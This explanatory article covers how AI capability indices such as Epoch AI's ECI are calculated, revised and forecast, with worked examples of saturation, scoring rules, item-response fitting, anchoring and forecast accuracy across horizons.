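# Forecasting AI Capability Indices: Methods, and Accuracy over Short and Long Horizons

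## What is forecast and how accuracy is scored

An AI capability index gives each AI model a single number, calculated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between models' values are meaningful, and the scale has no upper limit.

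### Why single benchmarks make poor long series

A single benchmark is simpler to forecast than a capability index, but it separates models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, treats a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If a model scores 50% and its successors improve in four equal steps of capability, their scores on a standard S-curve might be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The percentages alone would suggest that progress was slowing, even though capability rose steadily. The flat part at the bottom hides progress too. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was far more capable than its predecessor, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics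 problems.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the five best scores on a benchmark. It divides the gap between first and fifth place by the statistical error expected in that gap. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, and it approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Of the 60 text benchmarks the paper examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, which it classes as high or very high saturation.

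That count depends heavily on how the error is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 90%, this gives a saturation index of 0.95, while the plain number of questions gives 0.38, which is only moderate. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band under both methods, but the ranking from least to most saturated changed little, so it is more reliable than the count of 29.

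Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, against 55% of those older than five years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models score close together but well below the ceiling. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, so a flat stretch in a single series may mean that the benchmark is saturated, that models are stuck, or that the test is too small to show differences between them.

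An index avoids this problem by linking older, easier benchmarks to newer, harder ones through models tested on both. Forecasters then track the frontier, which is the highest index value among models released up to a given date.

### Three questions about one frontier

Forecasters try to predict at least three things about the frontier: the next leading model's score, the highest score on a given date, and the date the frontier will reach a given score. These are similar but distinct, and people often treat a forecast of one as a forecast of another.

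In the summer of 2026, the accuracy of a forecast depended on what was being forecast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no later model had beaten it in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 161.1 in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 161.6. The highest score by 1 September was therefore 162.5, but the next leading model's score and the date on which the frontier would reach 165 were still unknown. Epoch AI's trend line had crossed 165 in the last week of August, so it was 2.7 points too high as a forecast of the highest score on 1 September. Epoch AI describes the band around the line as a forecast of the next leading model, and the line could not yet be tested against that outcome.

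Within one edition of the index, the frontier can only stay flat or rise, so it moves up in steps. Epoch AI fits its trend line through the models that were the best at their release, which are at the start of each step. The gap arises because the line keeps rising between records while the frontier stays flat. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average, and in that time a line rising at 14 points a year gains two points. A forecast of the highest score by a given date should therefore be somewhat below the trend line, and a forecast of when the frontier will reach a given score should be somewhat later than the line indicates.

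### From points to days

Errors in score and errors in date convert into each other through the rate of progress:

error in days = 365 × error in points ÷ points gained per year

The same error in a forecast score means a larger error in the date when scores rise more slowly. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 2-point error comes to about 52 days. For models not trained to work through a problem at length before answering, Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year, so the same error comes to about 122 days.

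Converting points to days works less well when the frontier rises in steps than when it rises smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, about 0.3 points short of 162. The formula converts that shortfall to eight days, but the frontier did not pass 162 until Claude Fable 5, 47 days later.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon. This horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. A 2-point forecast error would then mean that the model can complete tasks about a third longer or a quarter shorter than expected. The relation may have changed since the launch, so this is only a rough guide.

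### Setting a forecast up so that it can fail

The forecast horizon is the time between the date a forecast is made and the date it is judged. It is unrelated to the METR time horizon, which is a property of a model. Epoch AI's weekly forecasts, based on data as of 1 September 2026, run to 1 January 2027, a forecast horizon of four months. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast as far as October 2028, a horizon of about three years.

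Resolution means settling a forecast question using a stated source on a stated date. For an index, the source has to include the vintage, meaning the edition published on a particular date. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's value can change after its release even if nobody has tested it again. A question should also say what happens in a tie. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Fable on the ECI. A question about "the next model to lead" could resolve either way on such a result, depending on its wording.

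A forecast can't be scored until its horizon has passed, so researchers also run backtests. A backtest fits a method to data up to a past date and scores it on later data. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line to data up to the start of September 2024, extended it for a year and found that it ran slightly below what models achieved. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, since the first reasoning models appeared that month.

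Backtests are easy to run, but they make forecasting methods look more accurate than they are. The person who designs one already knows the outcomes and can use that knowledge when choosing a straight line or a starting year. In a jointly fitted index, later test results are also used to estimate the values of earlier models, so a backtest on the current vintage uses numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

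### Ranges and calibration

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. It shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single number does not. For a leading model released on 12 November 2026, Epoch AI gives a central value of 168.0 and a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. At 14 points a year, that range equals about 250 days of progress. To build it, Epoch AI refits the trend on 500 resampled versions of the index, adds the scatter of past leaders around the line, and drops the lowest and highest 5% of the results. Because all 500 refits are straight lines, the interval accounts for noisy scores and some uncertainty about the slope, but not for a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate or level of progress.

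Forecasting questions normally resolve on the published central value, which is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's 90% range for the value of Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a forecast that misses the published value by 2 points may be as close to the model's true value as the published one is.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten of them contain the outcome. Ten forecasts are too few to check this reliably, because a forecaster whose 90% intervals really catch only 70% of outcomes still has a 15% chance of catching at least nine out of ten. Forecasts that cover overlapping periods are also affected by the same surprises, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*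 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text language models drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. The review is about forecasts of human-level AI. Forecasts of an index resolve sooner and with less ambiguity, but a forecast made several years ahead still can't be scored until those years have passed.

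### Measuring the error

For forecasts of a number, the usual measure is the root mean square error (RMSE). With n forecasts f and outcomes y:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is expressed in index points. Because it squares each error before averaging, large misses count for more. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have an average of 2 but an RMSE of 2.4.

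Some questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the frontier will reach 170 by the end of the year. The measure for those is the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For a whole distribution, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier calculation at every possible threshold and adds up the results. This penalizes probability placed far from the outcome more than probability placed near it.

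### Skill against a baseline

None of these measures reveals whether a forecast was any good, because some quantities are easier to predict than others. Skill is the improvement over a simple rule that anybody could have followed:

skill = 1 − (RMSE of the forecast ÷ RMSE of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Two baselines are natural for a frontier. "No change" assumes that today's record will stand, and "same rate as before" assumes that the record will keep rising at its past rate.

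The choice matters a good deal, as a hypothetical example based on a real trend shows. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. In the example, a similar speed-up raises the frontier's growth from about 7.4 to a steady 14 points a year. A forecaster then misses by 1.5 points at three months and by 6 points at two years. With only one forecast at each horizon, the RMSE equals the size of the miss.

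| | Three months ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rise | 3.5 points | 28 points |
| Forecaster's error | 1.5 | 6 |
| Error of "no change" | 3.5 | 28 |
| Skill against "no change" | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Error of "same rate as before" | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Skill against "same rate as before" | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The two-year forecast has four times the error of the three-month forecast but shows more skill on either baseline, because there was very little to get wrong at three months. A forecaster whose short-range forecasts have long had small errors may have barely improved on the old trend line.

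A "no change" baseline is too easy to beat when a series rises every year, because knowing that the frontier goes up is enough to beat it. A "same rate as before" baseline is harder to beat, at least while the rate holds. If progress had not sped up, that baseline might have missed by 1 point at three months and 3 points at two years, and the same forecaster, with the same errors, would have had skill scores of −0.5 and −1. Skill measured across a single trend break therefore depends as much on the break as on the forecaster.

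### Three approaches

Forecasters mainly use three methods: extending the trend, modelling its causes (chiefly the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms), and asking experts and crowds for their judgement. They disagree mostly about forecasts years ahead rather than months ahead. Ho and colleagues, who extended the trend in a straight line to 2028, point out that slower growth in computing power could flatten it and that AI systems doing AI research could steepen it. Those who extend trends reply, in effect, that the trend has held so far despite such concerns. Forecasters disagree about whether accuracy over the next few months is any evidence of accuracy over the next few years.

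## How capability indices are calculated

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI fits one capability value per model and two values per benchmark to reproduce the existing scores as closely as possible.

### The formula

Epoch AI has changed its fitting method since it launched the index, but it has kept the formula that Ho and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it in this form:

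score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale as C. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. The slope is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then goes from failing most of them to passing most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes it shallower.

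Take two hypothetical benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.15, and a hard one with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.10. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 82% | 18% |
| 150 | 95% | 38% |
| 160 | 99% | 62% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 82% |

On the easy benchmark, the step from 140 to 150 ECI points adds 13 percentage points to the expected score, and the step from 160 to 170 adds less than one. On the hard benchmark, every step adds about 20 percentage points or more. The ECI scale is linear in the sense that equal steps multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, where the odds are the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%. On the hard benchmark, ten more ECI points multiply the odds by 2.7, whatever the model's starting ECI.

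Real benchmarks can differ in slope more than these two. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that improvement would take the frontier two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

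The formula does not use release dates or computing power, so if the frontier rises in a straight line over time, that trend was not built in by assumption. However, the choice of curve determines which differences in capability count as equal, and a differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Ho and colleagues tried one alternative to the S-curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the S-curve, so their data gave little reason to prefer either.

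Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which supports giving each model a single capability value. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the values fitted by Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. A single value is still a simplification, and critics object that a model can be strong at coding and weak at reading images.

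### Which scores go in

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models with results on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks with one another.

The current index is larger. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with no model released before 2023. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own reports for 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which help to separate the weaker models. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI counts on its own tests and the independent leaderboards to limit that bias, since results from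 both are published whatever the outcome.

Raw percentages need some adjustment before they are comparable. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, and on a benchmark with faulty questions even a perfect model falls short of 100%. Epoch AI stretches each benchmark's range so that guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable score counts as 1:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (best attainable score − guessing score)

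Correcting for random guessing lowers a raw score of 70% on a four-option test to 60%. In the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, 43% of the problems had errors, so the highest attainable score was 57%. Dividing by that maximum raises a raw score of 40% to 70%.

A model often has several scores on one benchmark, because testers can let it reason for longer or run it through different providers. Epoch AI keeps the highest. In an earlier Epoch AI data table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 69% on a mock mathematics competition with extended reasoning and 40% without it. Under the current rule, only the 69% would count. The ECI therefore tracks a model's best performance, regardless of what it costs to run the model that way.

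The entry rule for models is now stricter than in the paper. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, its scores near 0% and 100% count too.

### Benchmarks in place of questions

The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Originally, each "item" is a single question, and the curve gives the probability that a person of a given ability answers it correctly. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ho and colleagues used a model's average score over roughly 16,000 questions, whereas standard item response theory would use whether each answer was right or wrong.

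The index uses benchmark averages because question-level results don't exist for many of the benchmarks, and averages allow it to cover a much wider range of difficulty. As a result, a subject's weight depends on how its questions are divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the influence of the same questions on the fit. FrontierMath comes close to this, since Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 are separate entries in the current list, but the tiers differ in difficulty, so the second entry adds some information.

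### Fitting by least squares

Ho and colleagues set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. A standard optimisation routine then adjusted all of them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the observed ones. Epoch AI used the same approach for the ECI at first, and still uses it for indices restricted to one subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity to minimise:

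Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1 ÷ (M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα² + ΣD² + ΣC²)

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The first part is the squared error, summed over all scores. The second part, regularization, is a small penalty on large values. Without it, a benchmark on which every model scores close to zero could be given almost any difficulty, because a difficulty of 400 would fit the scores about as well as 300. The divisor, M + 2B − 2, is the number of fitted values: one per model and two per benchmark, minus two that are fixed to set the scale. In the paper, there were 253 fitted values and 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value.

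When two benchmarks imply different capabilities for the same model, the fit gives a value between them. Suppose a model scores 90% on the easy benchmark above and 30% on the hard one. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α, which is 144.6 from the easy benchmark and 146.5 from the hard one. Least squares, leaving out the tiny penalty, gives 146.1. This is closer to the hard benchmark's estimate because, in that region, one ECI point changes the expected score by 2.1 percentage points on the hard benchmark and only 1.1 on the easy one.

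In practice, the benchmark difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so the routine estimates them together with the models' capabilities. The difficulty of a new, very hard benchmark is hard to estimate because nearly all the scores on it are close to zero, where the curve is flat and scores give little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

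### Setting the zero and the unit

The scores alone cannot determine the scale, because different sets of values predict exactly the same scores. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. In the example, the model at 140 would then have a capability of 70, the easy benchmark would have a difficulty of 65 and a slope of 0.30, and the predicted score would still be 82%. Statisticians call these identifiability problems. Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

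Ho and colleagues picked both with one benchmark, an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande. They fixed its slope at 1, which set the size of the unit, and shifted all the results so that its difficulty was 0. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed their estimates very little. The current ECI fixes the raw scale differently: the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to one. Epoch AI then converts the raw values with two models as anchors:

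ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The same anchors give a rough conversion from the paper's units to ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the 20 ECI points between them correspond to 0.84 of the paper's units, or about 24 points per unit. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data and define the models slightly differently. The paper's estimate for GPT-5 is for the high reasoning setting, while an early edition of the ECI assigned the value of 150 to the medium setting. The conversion still works fairly well. Of the 15 other notable models whose capabilities the paper lists, 12 convert to within 1.5 points of the values that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The largest gap is 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4.

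Anchoring makes scores less certain for models far above the anchors, which matters for forecasts. The two anchor models have no error range because they define the scale, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. In the September data, the 90% range is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which sits next to an anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which is well above both. Some of that difference would remain even with perfect data on Claude Fable 5. If the estimated gap between the anchors were 5% too small, a model listed at 140 would be half a point too high, and one listed at 162.5 would be 1.6 points too high. The frontier moves further from the anchors every year, so these errors will grow until Epoch AI picks new anchors.

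### From error bars to Bayesian intervals

Ho and colleagues calculated their error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the fitting error rose by 5%. These bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they don't give the probability that the true value lies within them.

Epoch AI later used the bootstrap, which produces a range with a stated probability. It draws a new dataset at random from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and refits the formula. After many rounds, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimates form a 90% interval. Having few scores for a model is a problem for this method. In the subject indices, Epoch AI resamples each model's own scores, and if a model has only four, more than 90% of resamples omit at least one.

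Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry presented Epoch AI's replacement for this method in a report dated 4 November 2026. The values quoted here are from September and predate it. The new version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and uses the scores to narrow them. A sampling program draws thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the data. Epoch AI converts each set to the 130–150 scale, publishes the mean for each model as its ECI, and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% credible interval. If the assumptions behind the fit are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's position relative to the anchors lies within that interval.

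Those assumptions include a description of noise. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same way wherever it occurs. The Epoch AI method uses a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, and lets the scatter shrink towards the ends of the range:

standard deviation = 2s × √(m(1 − m))

Here m is the expected score, and s is the benchmark's own noise level, measured as the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. The fit estimates s from the data. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%.

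A score near the ceiling gives less information about capability, even though it is less noisy, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. On the hard benchmark from the example, with that noise level, a score around 50% gives a model's capability to within about 4 ECI points (one standard deviation), while a score around 95% gives it only to within about 9. Four independent scores in the middle of the range would reduce the error to 2 points, which supports the rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90%.

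### Indices for a single subject

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that subject. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on other subjects. The cybersecurity version needs a separate fit with 34 extra benchmarks because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

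Forecasters can't use Epoch AI's subject-specific indices to compare long-run progress between subjects, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Equal growth in mathematics and software engineering therefore results from the scaling. A sudden jump by one model in one subject would still be visible.

### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average of benchmark scores. The average is easy to check, and a model's value doesn't change when other models get new results. But an average is only fair if every model is tested on the same benchmarks, and the publisher has to choose the weights, whereas the ECI's formula infers from the data how informative each benchmark is.

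An average also levels off as models approach the maximum scores on its benchmarks. With equal weights on the two hypothetical benchmarks, the models at 140, 150, 160 and 170 would average 50, 67, 81 and 91. Capability rises by the same amount each time, while the average gains 17 points, then 14, then 10. A forecaster who extended a straight line through the early averages would overestimate the later ones. Switching to harder benchmarks gives scores room to rise again, but the old and new averages are then on different scales.

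### Time, components and votes

METR's time horizon uses an S-curve too, with a measured quantity in place of an estimated difficulty. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI model on the same tasks. It then fits the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 would succeed on about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in minutes and hours, which are much easier to interpret than index points. But METR has to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for machines, and has to pay for the human timings. Ho and colleagues regard their own method as cheaper and more flexible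 but harder to interpret.

An older approach, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the combination that varies most in what is left over, and so on. Ho and colleagues recount that in 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a handful of such components explained much of the variation between language models. Within some model families, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The method allows for several abilities at once, but it treats each score as a weighted sum of them with no upper limit, and its basic form needs a score for every model on every benchmark. That makes it a poor fit for a series running from GSM8K to FrontierMath, since few models have meaningful scores on both. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI later applied it to nearly the same data as Ho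 and colleagues. His main component roughly matched their capability scale. A second separated out models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on head-to-head comparisons instead of test scores. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The ratings have no ceiling, because a stronger model can always beat the current leader. But they measure what voters like, which may include style as well as correctness, and they require a steady supply of votes. They also don't estimate how hard benchmarks are. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style leaderboards out of the ECI because the index's formula requires scores between 0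 and 1.

### Translating the index into task time

Since index points mean little by themselves, Ho and colleagues looked for a conversion into METR time horizons. They took the models that had both values, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested the line on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85):

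time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This formula takes C in the paper's units and gives the time horizon in minutes. The result is about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three hours for GPT-5. The time horizon doubles each time C rises by 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the 5 points Epoch AI reported when it launched the index.

Most single benchmarks did worse. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. An R² of 0.85 is also less impressive than it sounds, because both measures rise with release date and almost any two measures of AI progress would correlate over these years. The index's lead over most single benchmarks at the same task is better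 evidence in its favor.

Because the conversion is exponential, the implied time is very sensitive to changes in capability. An increase of 0.1 units in capability, about 2.4 ECI points, multiplies the implied time by exp(0.369), or about 1.45, and a decrease of the same size makes it 31% shorter. The September 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the implied time at the top is 2.7 times the implied time at the bottom, before allowing for any error in the line itself. Claude Fable 5 is also more than 12 points above GPT-5, the most capable model on the paper's list, so the conversion extrapolates well beyond the listed models.

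The ECI now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks. If forecasters repeated the test on today's index, some of the agreement between the two would come from this overlap, so they also could not interpret the result in the same way.

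## How far index values change when data and definitions change

The ECI values that forecasters try to predict can change later, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them whenever it refits the index. Two editions show how large these changes are. Epoch AI fitted the first to models released up to December 2025 and based the second on data from 1 September 2026. Both use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors. The last column of the table below converts each change into days of progress at 14 points a year.

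| Model | Data to December 2025 | Data to September 2026 | Change | In days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 | 10 |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 151.73 | −1.15 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 | 33 |

Excluding GPT-5, which is an anchor, the scores of the top 20 models in the earlier edition changed by an average of 0.84 points. Increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, and all 19 new scores were within the 90% ranges Epoch AI had given for the old ones. Some weaker models' scores changed more. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 2.5 points, to above its earlier range, and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a small programming model far below the anchors, rose by 11.

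Even small revisions can change which model leads. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and a quarter of a point behind it in the September edition. The highest score of 2025 also rose from 153.99 to 155.07, because only the later edition includes GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released that December. A forecast of 154 for that score would have been almost exactly right in the earlier edition but about a point too low in the later one.

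### Small revisions and long forecasts

The trend rises by 14 points a year, so one index point is about 26 days of progress. For a forecast three months ahead, a typical revision of 0.84 points is about a quarter of the 3.5-point rise in the trend. Over three years, it is only 2% of the 42-point rise.

This comparison assumes that revisions don't change the rate of progress. If they do, their effect on a forecast grows with the horizon. For example, a straight line from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out eleven months later, rises 12.7 points a year in the earlier edition and 11.3 in the September edition. Three years after Gemini 3 Pro, the two lines are about five points apart, although neither model's value changed by as much as one point. A trend fitted to a dozen models is less sensitive than a line through two, but revisions can still change its slope.

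The choice of benchmarks also affects the slope. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks, and measured the rate of progress. The median rate was 0.54 of their capability units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, but the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.64, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year. Forecasts made from opposite ends of that interval would differ by just over one point after three months and by about 15 points after three years. Epoch AI has mostly added benchmarks instead of dropping them at random, so its actual revisions should change the slope less.

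### Why the values change

Epoch AI has expanded the set of benchmarks quickly, from 41 to 59. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch AI had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in June and had just added another 13, seven of which went into the ECI. The first nine covered agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out using tools), cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. A model that does unusually well in those areas may rise in the index without having changed.

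New results can also change the estimated difficulty of an existing benchmark. Suppose every model scores close to zero on a hard benchmark until one reaches 40%. That result could mean that the model is much stronger than the others, or that the benchmark is easier than it seemed. One score isn't enough to tell which, so the model's index value still depends mainly on its other results. As more models score in the middle of the range, the difficulty becomes clearer, and the values of the models that got there first may change. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so such corrections are likely. Between the two editions, Gemini 3 Pro's value fell and GPT-5.2's rose, so the corrections don't all move recent models in the same direction.

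Faulty questions distort the gaps between models. On the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, they limited the attainable score to 57%. If the fit treats 100% as attainable and the benchmark has a slope of 0.10, two models with raw scores of 20% and 40% appear to be 9.8 ECI points apart. With the correct maximum, their adjusted scores are 35% and 70%, and the gap is 14.7 points. An undetected fault of this kind makes progress at the top look slower than it is. The effect on the whole index is much smaller, because FrontierMath is only one of many benchmarks and a refit would also change its slope. Epoch AI keeps the old FrontierMath sets in the index alongside the corrected ones, so any problems that appear in both versions count twice.

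Ho and colleagues point out that scores also depend on the prompt, the computing power available while the model answers, and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Outside leaderboards often use different scaffolds for different models. Because Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark, a later test can raise that score, for example by using a better scaffold, but not lower it.

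Epoch AI also acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and ten that they had not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so the difference may be due to chance. A constant bias would do little harm to a forecast because it would raise the starting value and the outcome equally, but a bias that grew or shrank would look like a change in the rate of progress.

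Even the anchors have changed slightly. In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member said that GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting had a value of 150, and that the "rough plan" was to keep the two anchor values as new benchmarks were added. The edition with data to December 2025 assigns 150 to the high setting instead. If the high setting were one point above the medium one on the old scale, this switch alone would lower a model's value from 160 to about 158.6.

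The September edition also leaves out models from before 2023, some with only three benchmark scores, that the earlier edition included. Epoch AI tested adding the older models and found that the rankings barely changed. The largest shift was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place. The inclusion rule therefore probably explains little of the change among leading models.

### Revisions to averages and time horizons

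A weighted average can change much more abruptly when its publisher replaces a benchmark. In the previous section's example, a model with an ECI of 160 averaged 81 on an easy and a hard benchmark. If the publisher replaced the easy one with a benchmark of difficulty 165 and slope 0.10, the same model would average 50. A forecaster would then need to know which version of the average a question refers to.

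When an index replaces a benchmark, the new average can include only models with scores on the replacement. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Of 421 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, only 103 had scores on all three of its less widely run tests of professional and agentic work. An average that required all three would leave out about three-quarters of the configurations.

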